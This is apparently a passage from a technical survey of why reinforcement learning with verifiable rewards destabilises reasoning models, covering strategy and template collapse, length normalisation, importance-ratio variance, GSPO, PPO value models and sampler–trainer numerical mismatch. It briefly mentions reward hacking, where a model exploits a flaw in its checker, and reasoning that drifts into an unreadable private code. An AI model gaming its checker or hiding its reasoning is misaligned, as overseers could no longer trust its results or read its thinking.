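where N is the number of test problems, P is the model's accuracy, and m is the smallest number of strategies it started with on any problem. The last term, γ, bounds the share of problems for which some rollout gives an answer that would be right for a different problem. With 500 problems, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% increases the required number by a factor of about 1.9. Training thus reduces the number of strategies while higher accuracy requires more of them, and accuracy eventually breaks down.

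Huang and colleagues also propose an early warning called the Mirrored Entanglement Index (MEI). For each rollout i in a group of G, let $v_i$ be the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's logits. Then

$$\mathrm{MEI} = \frac{\left\lVert\sum_{i=1}^{G} v_i\right\rVert^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}\lVert v_i\rVert^2}$$

The index is 1 when the rollouts' gradients are unrelated and G when they are identical. The researchers set the alarm at 1.013, three standard deviations above normal, based on measurements of two models before reinforcement learning. With 16 rollouts and gradients of equal size, that corresponds to an average cosine similarity of only about 0.0009. In one GRPO run, the index crossed this level early in training and surged later, before accuracy collapsed. The alarm can therefore show that a run has left the normal range, but not how soon it will fail.

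A fixed KL penalty does not reliably prevent this concentration. In a simplified version of the problem, the optimal policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of choosing the best strategy over the second best by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where Δ is the difference in their rewards and β is the penalty's strength. With Δ = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the odds grow by a factor of about 22,000.

Huang and colleagues instead have another model suggest four solution methods for every training problem. They also penalise the policy when correct solutions using one method gain probability faster than those using the others. On AIME 2026, Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% with this approach and 43.3% with GRPO. Adding only the suggested methods to GRPO left the score at 43.3%, so the gain depended on balancing the methods during training.

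### Reasoning templates in agents

An agent is a model that takes actions over several turns, such as moving boxes in a puzzle or searching a shop's website. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found in *RAGEN-2* that agents can drift into reasoning that varies in wording but hardly depends on the situation. For instance, a puzzle agent might make a different general remark about planning carefully each time without considering where the boxes are. The researchers call this template collapse.

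If X is the situation and Z is the reasoning, the total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

The total variety in a model's reasoning has two parts. The first, mutual information, measures how much one can tell about the situation from the reasoning it produced. The second is the variety within a single situation, which entropy curves track. In template collapse, mutual information falls while the entropy within each situation stays high.

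The training software estimates mutual information by calculating the probability the model assigns to each piece of reasoning in every situation in the batch. Reasoning that fits its situation should be most probable in the one that produced it. With 64 situations, pure templates would match the right one only 1.6% of the time. In the experiments, this match rate fell well before task performance did. Across runs, the best measure of this kind had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy.

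Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to updates in which rewards vary too little. When all rollouts from one situation score about the same, the task provides only a weak training signal. KL penalties and entropy bonuses still apply with the same strength in every situation, so they erase the differences between the model's responses to different situations. To test this, the researchers trained four runs, each on a different quarter of the situations ranked by how much rewards varied. Both performance and mutual information declined steadily from the quarter with the most variation to the one with the least.

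Their remedy trains only on the situations where rewards vary most. With PPO, it raised a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate on the box puzzle Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%. The average over four tasks improved for every algorithm they tested, although results on some tasks got slightly worse. In a navigation game, the advantage disappeared when the environment became very random, because the differences in reward then came mostly from luck.

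### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen the base model?

If training mainly concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already produce, it may make the model more reliable without making it more capable. Yang Yue and colleagues argued for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but base models solved more when both had many attempts. On this reading, training left the models unable to solve some problems their base models could solve, and able to solve few new ones.

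Liu, Diao and colleagues argue the opposite in *ProRL* (2025), that prolonged training can give a model abilities its base model lacks. They combined clip-higher with a KL penalty to keep entropy from collapsing over a long run. Park and colleagues' clipping experiments also suggest that part of the narrowing comes from the training recipe rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

Yuan and colleagues followed individual problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, mostly early on, but more problems that had been solvable stopped being so, and the average pass@256 fell. A falling average therefore shows a net loss but doesn't rule out new abilities. However, failing 256 times doesn't prove that the base model couldn't solve a problem, because a model with a 0.2% success rate fails all 256 attempts about 60% of the time.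 The held-out problems in the previous section, which the base model practically never solved in 1,024 attempts, are stronger evidence.

Pass@k at large k is also an imperfect measure of reasoning. Suppose a model spreads its guesses evenly over 50 possible answers, one of them correct. Its pass@256 is 99.4% even if it never reasons soundly. If training makes it always give the same wrong answer, its pass@256 falls to zero, although it has lost no reasoning ability. Answer formatting can also distort comparisons between base and trained models. When Yuan and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box in the output, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark, so some apparent gains from reinforcement learning come from better formatting.

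Standard training reduces coverage at large k in many of these experiments, but the evidence no longer supports the claim that it can only sharpen abilities the model already has. How much training adds depends on which problems keep receiving updates and how varied the model's outputs remain.

### When narrowing is harmless

Narrowing does little harm when the model loses only alternative wordings, or when it already solves the problem and gets only one attempt. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, an algorithm called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training. When always choosing the most probable token, the resulting 3-billion-parameter model still solved 61% of MATH-500 problems, and the 7-billion-parameter model solved 71%.

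A small set of answers can also make losing strategies less harmful. Huang and colleagues found that GPQA, a science test with four choices per question, didn't follow their pattern of collapse. With so few choices, a rollout for one question often gives the right answer to another, so γ is close to 1 and, under their theory, the model no longer needs to keep many strategies.

This loss of variety matters more if training will continue on harder problems. Song and colleagues found that a model that has settled on one method for the problems it solves may also try fewer different answers on those it doesn't. When that happens, the model takes longer to find its first correct answer to an unsolved problem.

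## Why does longer reasoning make the training signal noisier?

In a 10,000-token chain of thought, a few decisive steps get the same score as thousands of tokens that made little difference, so longer rollouts add noise to each update. They also magnify small errors in the importance ratios. Researchers disagree about how much of the instability in long runs this noise explains.

### One score for thousands of tokens

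Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions led to a result. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as an active research problem for reasoning models. GRPO relies on averaging over many rollouts. A token that makes no difference appears equally often in successes and failures, so the updates to its probability cancel out, while a helpful token becomes more likely on average.

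This averaging can take a long time. Suppose the policy writes a step in one of two ways, each half the time, and one leads to the right answer in 60% of rollouts and the other in 40%. After about 100 rollouts, the expected difference is twice its standard error, which is large enough to detect fairly reliably. If the success rates are 51% and 49%, reaching the same ratio takes about 10,000 rollouts. In a long chain with many chances to recover, most single choices probably change the success rate by two percentage points or less.

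Meanwhile, all the other tokens push the weights in random directions. He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, estimate how this noise grows. Leaving out clipping and importance ratios, rollout i contributes the gradient

$$g_i = \hat A_i\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\nabla_\theta\log p_{i,t},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(g_i)\approx V L_i$$

where $L_i$ is its length and V is the variance that one token contributes. The estimate assumes that every token contributes the same variance and that the contributions are uncorrelated. The second assumption would be exact if the advantage were a fixed number, because the average of $\nabla_\theta \log p_{i,t}$ over the policy's choices is zero at every step. It is only approximate here, since the advantage depends on the final answer.

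The first assumption is more approximate. When a policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities π and 1 − π, the squared norm of the log-probability gradient with respect to their logits averages 2π(1 − π). A 50/50 choice therefore contributes about 25 times as much variance as a 99/1 choice. The variance grows in proportion to length only if longer rollouts contain about the same share of uncertain tokens. He et al. tested the relationship between variance and length by sampling 128 rollouts from Qwen2.5-7B for one math problem. In the last layer's attention weights, the squared distance of a rollout's gradient from the average grew roughly in proportion to the rollout's length.

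If variance is proportional to length, the typical size of the noise grows with the square root of length, so going from 100 tokens to 10,000 makes the noise ten times as large. If the useful part of the gradient stays the same size, an equally precise update requires 100 times as many rollouts, each 100 times as long.

### The side effect of dividing by length

GRPO limits this noise by dividing each rollout's gradient by its length. Other algorithms average differently. The table gives their noise relative to the size of the average gradient, calculated with the formulas of He and colleagues for a group of two rollouts, one of 100 tokens and one of 10,000.

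| Method | Combined gradient | Relative noise |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | $\frac{1}{G}\sum_i g_i/L_i$ | 10 |
| DAPO | $\sum_i g_i\,/\sum_i L_i$ | 50 |
| Dr. GRPO | $\frac{1}{GM}\sum_i g_i$, with M a constant | 50 |

The noise is in units of $\sqrt V/\lVert\nabla J\rVert$, where $\nabla J$ is the true gradient of the average reward. GRPO is five times less noisy here because it gives the long rollout so little weight.

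That weighting also favors long wrong answers over short ones, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out. If two wrong rollouts both have an advantage of −1, each token gets a penalty of 0.01 in a 100-token rollout but only 0.001 in a 1,000-token rollout, so training discourages the longer one less. Among correct rollouts, the weighting favors short answers, because each of their tokens gets a larger reward.

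Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") corrects this by dividing by a constant, such as the maximum output length. It also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems. The standard deviation is 0.24 with one success in 16 attempts and 0.5 with eight, so dividing by it roughly doubles the relative weight of the harder problem.

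Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with both algorithms. With GRPO, outputs kept getting longer even when the reward had nearly stopped improving. With Dr. GRPO, the growth leveled off and wrong answers became much shorter, while reasoning performance held up. Some of the growth in length that researchers had attributed to deeper reasoning may therefore come from the averaging rule. Liu and colleagues found the same rule in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although PPO's formula doesn't call for it. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both correct and incorrect rollouts led to longer outputs than training on correct ones alone.

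He and colleagues designed VL Norm to keep noise low without the bias. It weights rollouts by 1/L, or a milder power of it, but rescales the weights so that they add up to the same total in every group. On the number puzzle Countdown, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO and VL Norm needed 375 steps to reach the accuracy that DAPO alone reached in 1,000. They call the method unbiased, but their proof treats a rollout's length as unrelated to its gradient. Within a group, a weight of 1/L still reduces the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer, so the method doesn't fully solve the problem that Liu and colleagues identified.

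### How small errors in the ratios compound

Length causes further trouble when the software reuses a batch for several updates, or when the sampling and training programs compute slightly different probabilities, as the next section explains. To correct exactly for the gap between the sampling policy and the one being trained, the software would weight each rollout by the product of its importance ratios:

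$$w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{L_i}\rho_{i,t},\qquad \log w_i=\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\log\rho_{i,t}$$

*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the log-ratios are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, their sum over $t$ tokens has variance $t\sigma^2$. If $\sigma = 0.01$, a typical token's probability is off by about 1%, and $\log w$, the sum over a rollout of $L$ tokens, has a standard deviation of $0.01\sqrt L$.

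To find the variance of the weight itself, suppose that $\log w$ follows a normal distribution. The average weight under the sampling policy must be 1, which gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(w)=e^{L\sigma^2}-1$$

The last column uses a standard rule of thumb that n weighted samples are worth about n/(1 + Var(w)) unweighted ones.

| Tokens | Spread of $\log w$ | Variance of w | Effective share of rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
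| 10 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 3.2 | 22,000 | 0.005% |

At 10,000 tokens, half the rollouts have a weight below 0.61 and about 2% have a weight above 4.5, so a few rollouts can dominate the update. In direct-answer training, with perhaps ten tokens per output, the same error per token is harmless. Real errors are not fully independent, but Zhang and colleagues saw the spread grow along the output during training.

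GRPO avoids the product by weighting each token with only its own ratio. These weights stay close to 1, but they are biased because they leave out how likely the current policy is to reach that token. Suppose an update has halved the probability of the first 500 tokens of a rollout. Every later token should then count half as much, but GRPO gives it full weight. Developers therefore have to choose between a correct weight that varies wildly on long outputs and a steadier one that is systematically wrong.

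As a compromise, Zhang and colleagues weight each token by the product of the ratios up to that token and leave out the later ones, which add noise without correcting anything. When the two policies are close, the variance of the weight at token $t$ in an output of $L$ tokens is smaller than that of the whole-output weight by a factor of about $L/t$, so early tokens benefit most and the last token doesn't benefit. Because the product varies more as it includes more ratios, they also widen the clipping range in proportion to $\sqrt t$. On competition math with a Python tool, the method had the best average score with models of 4 and 14 billion parameters. However, the proof that it is unbiased requires an advantage that depends only on the text so far, whereas in the experiments they gave every token an advantage based on the final score.

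### GSPO averages over the whole output

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, argue that GRPO's token ratios are a misuse of importance weighting. Weighting corrects a mismatch between policies by averaging over many samples, but GRPO has only one sampled token for each position in each rollout. They propose matching the unit of training to the unit of reward, which is the complete output. Their algorithm, GSPO, replaces the token ratios with

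$$s_i=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{L_i}\rho_{i,t}\right)^{1/L_i}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\log\rho_{i,t}\right)$$

and clips or keeps each rollout as a whole. Averaging the logarithms makes the noise shrink with length. With σ = 0.01 and 10,000 tokens, the spread of $\log s_i$ is only 0.0001, which is why GSPO needs much narrower clipping limits than GRPO.

Zheng and colleagues compared GRPO and GSPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its internal subnetworks (the experts) for each token. A single update changed about 10% of the experts the model chose for the same text, which made token ratios fluctuate. GRPO trained properly only with Routing Replay, a technique that records the original choice of experts and reuses it. GSPO trained stably without it and achieved better results on mathematics and programming with the same amount of computation, even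 though it clipped about 100 times as many tokens. The researchers take this as evidence that GRPO's token-level signal is noisy. They used GSPO to train the Qwen3 models, and *Glasseek* (2026) builds on it to train search agents.

The reason for GSPO's success is less clear. Zhang and colleagues note that the length-averaged ratio is also biased, because it no longer equals the correct weight. If a 10,000-token rollout has become 2.7 times as likely as it was, its correct weight is 2.7, but $s_i$ is 1.0001. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested whether the ratio matters by removing it as a weight and keeping only the clipping. On the same Qwen3 model, the reward curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped. This is expected if clipping already keeps the weights very close to 1, and it suggests that GSPO works mainly by discarding rollouts whose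 probability has changed too much.

Treating the output as one unit also has drawbacks. *HISPO* (2026) criticizes GSPO for not distinguishing between segments of the reasoning, and *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) warns that GSPO's tight clipping may slow learning.

The Qwen team later gave a more favorable account of token ratios. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, write each ratio as $1+\delta_t$ and use the approximation

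$$\prod_t(1+\delta_t)\approx 1+\sum_t\delta_t$$

They show that a token-level objective has the same gradient as the whole-output objective to first order, so training on tokens is justified while the two policies remain close. The policies must be closer for longer outputs. If every $\delta_t$ is 0.0001, the product is 1.105 and the approximation is 1.1 for 1,000 tokens, but for 10,000 tokens the product is 2.72 and the approximation is 2.

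### Why PPO's value estimate fails on long outputs

PPO's reward-predicting network, the value model, offers a more direct answer to the credit problem. If its prediction rises after a token, that token gets credit. PPO combines these changes into an advantage:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1}\lambda^l\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Here T is the output length, V is now the value model's prediction, $r_t$ is the reward at step t (zero until the end), and λ controls how much later changes count. This can in principle distinguish a sound step from a later mistake in the same rollout, but it failed badly on long reasoning in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, where Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B with a context limit of about 8,000 tokens. PPO reached 5.6% on AIME, compared with 35.8% for GRPO.

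Yuan and colleagues found two causes, the first of which was how the value model is initialized. Developers often start it from a reward model, which is trained to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished text a low score. The value model's predictions therefore rise as the text becomes more complete, whether or not the reasoning is good. These false gains add up, so early tokens get the largest advantages, and the reasoning model learned to write much shorter outputs.

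The second cause was λ, which is usually 0.95 and also determines the value model's training targets. The final reward's contribution to these targets shrinks by a factor of λ with each token further back from the end. At 10 tokens from the end, 60% of it remains, compared with 0.6% at 100 tokens and practically nothing at 1,000. The value model therefore gets almost no information about how early steps affect the answer.

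They fixed the first problem by training the value model on outputs from a fixed policy before reinforcement learning began. For the second, they used λ = 1 for the value model's targets, so the reward no longer faded, and a lower λ for the policy's advantages. This raised AIME accuracy to 41.9%. With λ = 1 for the policy as well, accuracy was only 29.4%, which suggests that noise in the advantages substantially lowers accuracy. At a limit of 16,000 tokens, PPO with both fixes scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. Token-level credit can therefore work on long outputs, but only if the value model is accurate from the start.

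### Errors that don't average out

Random errors tend to cancel over many updates, while an error that always points the same way accumulates. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, a paper from the ICML machine learning conference, argue that this second kind is the main driver of an important form of instability. They consider what happens when a training rule multiplies token t's usual contribution $X_{i,t}$ by some weight $\varphi_{i,t}$. This adds a hidden term to the objective:

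$$\Delta J=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{i,t}X_{i,t}\,(\varphi_{i,t}-1)\right]$$

If the weights are related to the contributions, the term is not zero and the optimizer increases it along with the intended reward. Dong and colleagues call this objective-level hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in the checker, but objective-level hacking can occur even when the checker is perfect. Token-level clipping is one source of this distortion because it gives some tokens a weight of zero.

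The researchers tested the idea on Qwen3-30B-A3B. They measured the mismatch between the token probabilities computed by the sampling software and those computed by the training software, which often grows before a run collapses. The mismatch grew faster when they narrowed GRPO's upper clipping limit, but it did not grow abnormally with GSPO. They then distorted the GSPO runs by changing the weight of tokens with a probability below 0.1. Raising the weight by as little as 20% made the mismatch grow, and larger increases made it grow faster and damaged performance irreversibly. Lowering the weight also made the mismatch grow.

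For comparison, they multiplied token weights by random numbers that averaged 1, and the mismatch did not grow abnormally. This is evidence against the earlier GSPO paper's explanation that high-variance noise in the token ratios causes instability. But the random numbers were independent for each token, so their effects would largely cancel within a long rollout. The test doesn't rule out harm from noise shared by a whole rollout, such as a badly wrong output weight.

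Dong and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a distorted objective increases the mismatch, which distorts the objective further. This could explain why neither they nor the GSPO researchers could rescue a collapsing run by returning to an earlier checkpoint. A 7-billion-parameter model without experts showed the same pattern, but its mismatch rose by only 2% while the mixture-of-experts model's rose by 88%. The researchers say other mechanisms may also contribute to collapse.

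### When formatting tokens take over

Some tokens matter far more than others because they control the output's structure. For example, a tool-using agent writes special tokens to open a tool call and to end its turn. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced a sudden collapse to these tokens. They trained two small Qwen models, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on multi-turn tasks and gave positive reward only when the whole interaction succeeded.

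At first, the smaller model kept tool calls and ordinary replies separate, but then fragments of tool-call formatting began to appear in its replies. Eventually, training made control tokens so probable that most outputs were little more than the marker that opens a tool call followed by the marker that ends the turn, and the success rate fell close to zero.

The model could still use tools. Its performance remained relatively stable when the researchers changed the prompt format. They attribute the collapse to a lack of supervision over structure during exploration. A single score for the whole interaction does not identify the one misplaced marker that spoiled an otherwise sound attempt.

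Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning made the smaller model's training smooth. The larger model still collapsed occasionally, though it performed much better before collapsing. Alternating between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also improved stability, but the models then did worse on unfamiliar formats and content. Both models were small and trained on only 300 questions, so larger models may be more stable.

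### Drift in the language of reasoning

The final score also leaves the wording of the reasoning largely unconstrained. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that a reward for correct answers alone allows the language of the reasoning to drift without limit. They define the drift of a policy π as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb E_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\mathrm{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

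where $P_{\mathrm{human}}$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers in human language. Imagine a model that gradually switches to a private code but keeps giving the same answers. Its reward stays the same while its probability of writing ordinary English approaches zero, so the divergence grows toward infinity. Supervised fine-tuning can't drift this far as long as it keeps improving its fit to the example text, because abandoning that text would make the fit worse.

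According to a further theorem, any fixed limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach. To get the highest reward, a model must put all its probability on the best answer. Human language gives some probability to other answers too, so the measure of drift becomes infinite even if the reasoning stays in plain English. The theorem therefore doesn't show that useful reasoning has to become unreadable, and the researchers have not yet tested it in experiments.

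One experiment compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on grade-school math, using three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and five seeds for each method. It measured readability by giving other models part of a chain of thought, without the question, and asking them to guess the answer it would reach. For Llama and Gemma, the chains from reinforcement learning were harder to follow than those from supervised fine-tuning. Models from different runs of the same base model were also less able to follow one another's chains, so each had drifted in its own way. For Qwen, there was almost no difference in readability.

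Sullivan and Koller explain the exception by how much each model had to learn. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its gain came from learning to stop after the first answer. Llama and Gemma started with very low accuracy and had to learn new behavior. This fits research they cite, which found that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the base model when they exist. But three small models and one dataset are weak evidence for a general rule, and the drift was milder than in some leading models, which have produced unreadable passages.

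### Why training works despite the noise

With so little feedback for so much text, it is surprising that RLVR works at all, a puzzle that *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) takes up. A right-or-wrong score with success probability p carries on average

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is at most 1 bit, when p is one half, and only 0.08 bits when p is 0.01. Supervised training, by contrast, gets information from every token.

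A reasoning model may not need to learn much. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, studied LoRA, a method that freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. At the smallest setting, rank 1, LoRA trains 8,192 numbers for a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix instead of 16.8 million. In reinforcement learning, this performed as well as training all the weights. If a million rollouts supply at most a million bits, a small addition has plenty of room to store that information. LoRA needs about 67% of the computation of full training, according to Hugging Face's guide to the paper.

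This result shows that small updates are enough, but not that they are more stable. The training rule was also simple. It subtracted the group's average reward from each reward and multiplied the result by each token's importance ratio. This is close to REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method that PPO was meant to improve on. Ahmadian and colleagues had likewise found that treating a whole reply as one action worked well, although their replies were short.

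The later Qwen experiments extend this finding to a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts reasoning model. When Zheng and colleagues made only one update from each batch, the basic policy gradient with a correction for software differences was the most stable method they tested. Long outputs alone did not make it unstable, which suggests that reusing old rollouts causes much of the instability. But each batch takes a lot of compute to generate, and this approach uses it for only one update. When the researchers made several updates per batch to speed up learning, they needed both clipping and Routing Replay to keep training stable.

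## How can small numerical differences make training collapse?

Most reinforcement learning systems run the model in two separate programs, one that generates the rollouts and one that updates the weights. Even with identical weights and text, the two programs compute different probabilities for the same token. Most of the differences are tiny, but training can amplify them until the reward collapses. In some experiments, researchers stabilized collapsing runs just by making both programs do exactly the same arithmetic.

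### Two programs for one model

Generating rollouts takes most of the time in training. According to Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a single batch of 32,000-token rollouts from a 32-billion-parameter model can take hours. Developers therefore generate rollouts with a program built for speed, such as vLLM or SGLang (the sampler). A second program, such as FSDP or Megatron (the trainer), recomputes the probability of every token, updates the weights and sends them back to the sampler.

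Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of additions can change a sum. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*, give an example in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training. The next number after 2 that this format can store is 2.015625. Adding 0.0078125 to 2 gives a result exactly halfway between them, which is rounded to 2. Adding it a second time gives 2 again. But if the computer first adds the two small numbers to get 0.015625, the total is 2.015625.

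In every layer, a language model adds up thousands of products in an order that depends on the kernel, the low-level program that carries out an operation on the chip. The sampler and the trainer use different kernels because the sampler generates one token at a time for many rollouts, while the trainer processes whole rollouts at once. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), a study from ByteDance, explains that even a single kernel can give different results for the same input. When the batch size changes, the software divides the work differently and adds the numbers in another order. A rollout's probabilities can therefore depend on which other rollouts share its batch.

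Developers often knowingly widen the gap by running the sampler in a coarser 8-bit format so that generation takes less compute. Marek and Ryabinin (2026) point out in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* that two separately written programs can also contain different bugs.

The mismatch is small on average but large for a few tokens. In ByteDance's runs with Qwen3-1.7B, the largest gaps in log-probability were close to 1.0, which means that one program gave the token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did. In a solution by Qwen3-8B, the sampler continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer gave its highest probability, 56%, to a colon and a line break. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training*, found tokens in Qwen2.5-32B to which the sampler gave a probability of 1 and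 the trainer a probability of 0. The training is therefore off-policy, meaning that the trainer learns from text its own policy did not write, although the update rule assumes that it did.

### How rounding errors bias the updates

Unlikely tokens suffer most from errors in the model's raw scores. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens, and the sampler and trainer disagree by ε about the difference between their scores. For a token with probability p, the disagreement in log-probability is about

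$$(1-p)\,\varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.1, a token with a probability of 0.99 changes by 0.1%, and one with a probability of 0.01 by about 10%. In real runs too, the mismatch is worst at low-probability tokens, according to *LLM-RL Training Stability*, a blog post that summarises several of these investigations. The size of the mismatch also varied between three models of Nvidia chip.

The sampler draws tokens more often when it overrates them, so these errors don't cancel out. Suppose the trainer gives each of 100 unlikely tokens a probability of 0.001, while the sampler gives half of them 0.0015 and the other half 0.0005. The sampler's errors average zero across the 100 tokens, but three-quarters of the unlikely tokens it draws come from the overrated half.

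Marek and Ryabinin show how such a bias enters the update. At a given point in a rollout, let $p_v$ and $q_v$ be the probabilities that the trainer and the sampler give to token v, and let $s_v = \nabla_\theta \log p_v$ be the direction that makes the token more probable. If R is the reward or advantage, the expected update is

$$\mathbb E_q[R\,s]=\underbrace{\mathbb E_q[R]\,\bar s}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_q(R,s)}_{\text{signal}},\qquad \bar s=\sum_v q_v s_v$$

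The signal depends on which tokens led to higher rewards, while the drift depends on rewards only through their average and so contains no information about which tokens were good. The drift pushes the raw score of token v by $\mathbb E_q[R]\,(q_v-p_v)$, which is zero when sampler and trainer agree. When they disagree and the average reward is positive, the drift pulls the trainer toward the sampler's probabilities.

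Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.11 when the trainer gives it 0.10. Training moves the trainer toward 0.11, and it would settle there if the sampler never changed. But the software keeps copying the trainer's new weights into the sampler. After the next copy, the sampler, with the same error, gives the token about 0.12, and the trainer moves toward that value. The token becomes steadily more probable even if it has no effect on the reward.

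GRPO subtracts the group average, which reduces the drift but doesn't remove it, because advantages add up to zero over the group but not at each point in a rollout. The expected advantage is positive after a promising start, which moves the trainer toward the sampler, and negative after a mistake, which moves it away.

To test this account, Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-1.7B on the number puzzle Countdown with small artificial errors in the sampler's weights. When the sampler received new weights after every step, training was least stable with rewards of 1 and 0, which produce the most drift, and most stable when the group average was subtracted from the rewards. When the sampler stayed fixed, training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0. These results fit the common experience that supervised fine-tuning works well on text from a completely different model, while reinforcement learning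 can fail because of rounding errors.

### From biased updates to collapse

*When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts with four failed GRPO runs that trained Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems over several turns with a tool, using 1,024 rollouts per step and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Each run improved for a while, then its gradients exploded and the model collapsed. The usual fixes didn't help. Some of the runs made only one update per batch, so reuse of old rollouts could not fully explain the failures, and the researchers looked for a cause in the underlying software.

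They describe the collapse as a vicious cycle, which probably works as follows:

1. The sampler draws an unlikely token that it overrates.
2. The trainer gives the token the whole rollout's advantage. Because its probability is low, its gradient is large, and if the rollout succeeded, the update makes the token more probable.
3. Many such updates move the weights in a biased direction.
4. At the new weights, the two programs disagree more, and the next batch contains more of these tokens.

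The last step is the least obvious, because it requires rounding error to change during training even on the same hardware. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Precision*, found that gradient noise and mismatch rise together during training. The later paper version (2026) reports that the size of the mismatch depends strongly on the model's current weights and that smaller updates suppress it. This is consistent with the experiments by Dong and colleagues in the previous section, where distorting the training objective made the mismatch grow.

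The clearest evidence that mismatch alone can cause collapse comes from ByteDance's study. ByteDance researchers built VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit, and compared it with vLLM in otherwise identical runs. They used REINFORCE with one update per batch, so there was no clipping or old data. With vLLM, Qwen3-30B-A3B improved until step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 29.3% to 6.7%. With VeXact, the model kept improving, reaching a reward of 0.753 and a score of 53.4%. A 1.7-billion-parameter model without experts was also much more stable with VeXact.

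The next experiment used GRPO, which needs each token's probability at the time of sampling to compute the importance ratio. Many systems have the trainer recompute this probability with the old weights. The ratio then starts at exactly 1 for every token, so it doesn't reflect the mismatch. With this setup, Qwen3-1.7B's reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partially recovered, then fell almost to zero at around step 1,665. With VeXact, it stayed near 0.93.

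Early in the decline, the measured KL divergence between the old and new policies looked almost the same as in the healthy run, so that curve alone did not reveal the problem. The mismatch was distorting the updates differently for positive and negative advantages, and averaging over the batch hid this.

Using the probabilities that the sampler recorded corrects the ratio, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. The trainer still computes gradients from its own version of the policy, and a change that makes a token more likely there may make it less likely in the sampler. The researchers checked this in the first 10 steps of a run on grade-school math problems. When they recomputed the probabilities of earlier rollouts after an update, 17.3% of the tokens had a probability that had moved in the opposite direction to their advantage, compared with none under VeXact. The benefit of VeXact in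 GRPO training held across three seeds.

### When a token goes to another expert

In mixture-of-experts models, small numerical differences can also change which experts process a token. In each layer, a router scores the experts and sends the token to the highest-scoring ones. Suppose two experts are nearly tied for the last place, with scores of 2.001 and 2.000 in the sampler but 2.000 and 2.001 in the trainer. The trainer then sends the token to a different expert than the sampler did, which can change the final probabilities far more than ordinary rounding would.

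A common fix is Routing Replay, which reuses recorded expert selections. Zheng and colleagues at Qwen compared two versions on a 30-billion-parameter model, with the sampler in an 8-bit format and the trainer in bfloat16. Vanilla Routing Replay reuses the experts that the trainer selected with the old weights. This stops the routing from changing between updates, but the sampler may still have used different experts. Rollout Routing Replay, from Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), reuses the sampler's selections, which also removes the routing mismatch between sampler and trainer.

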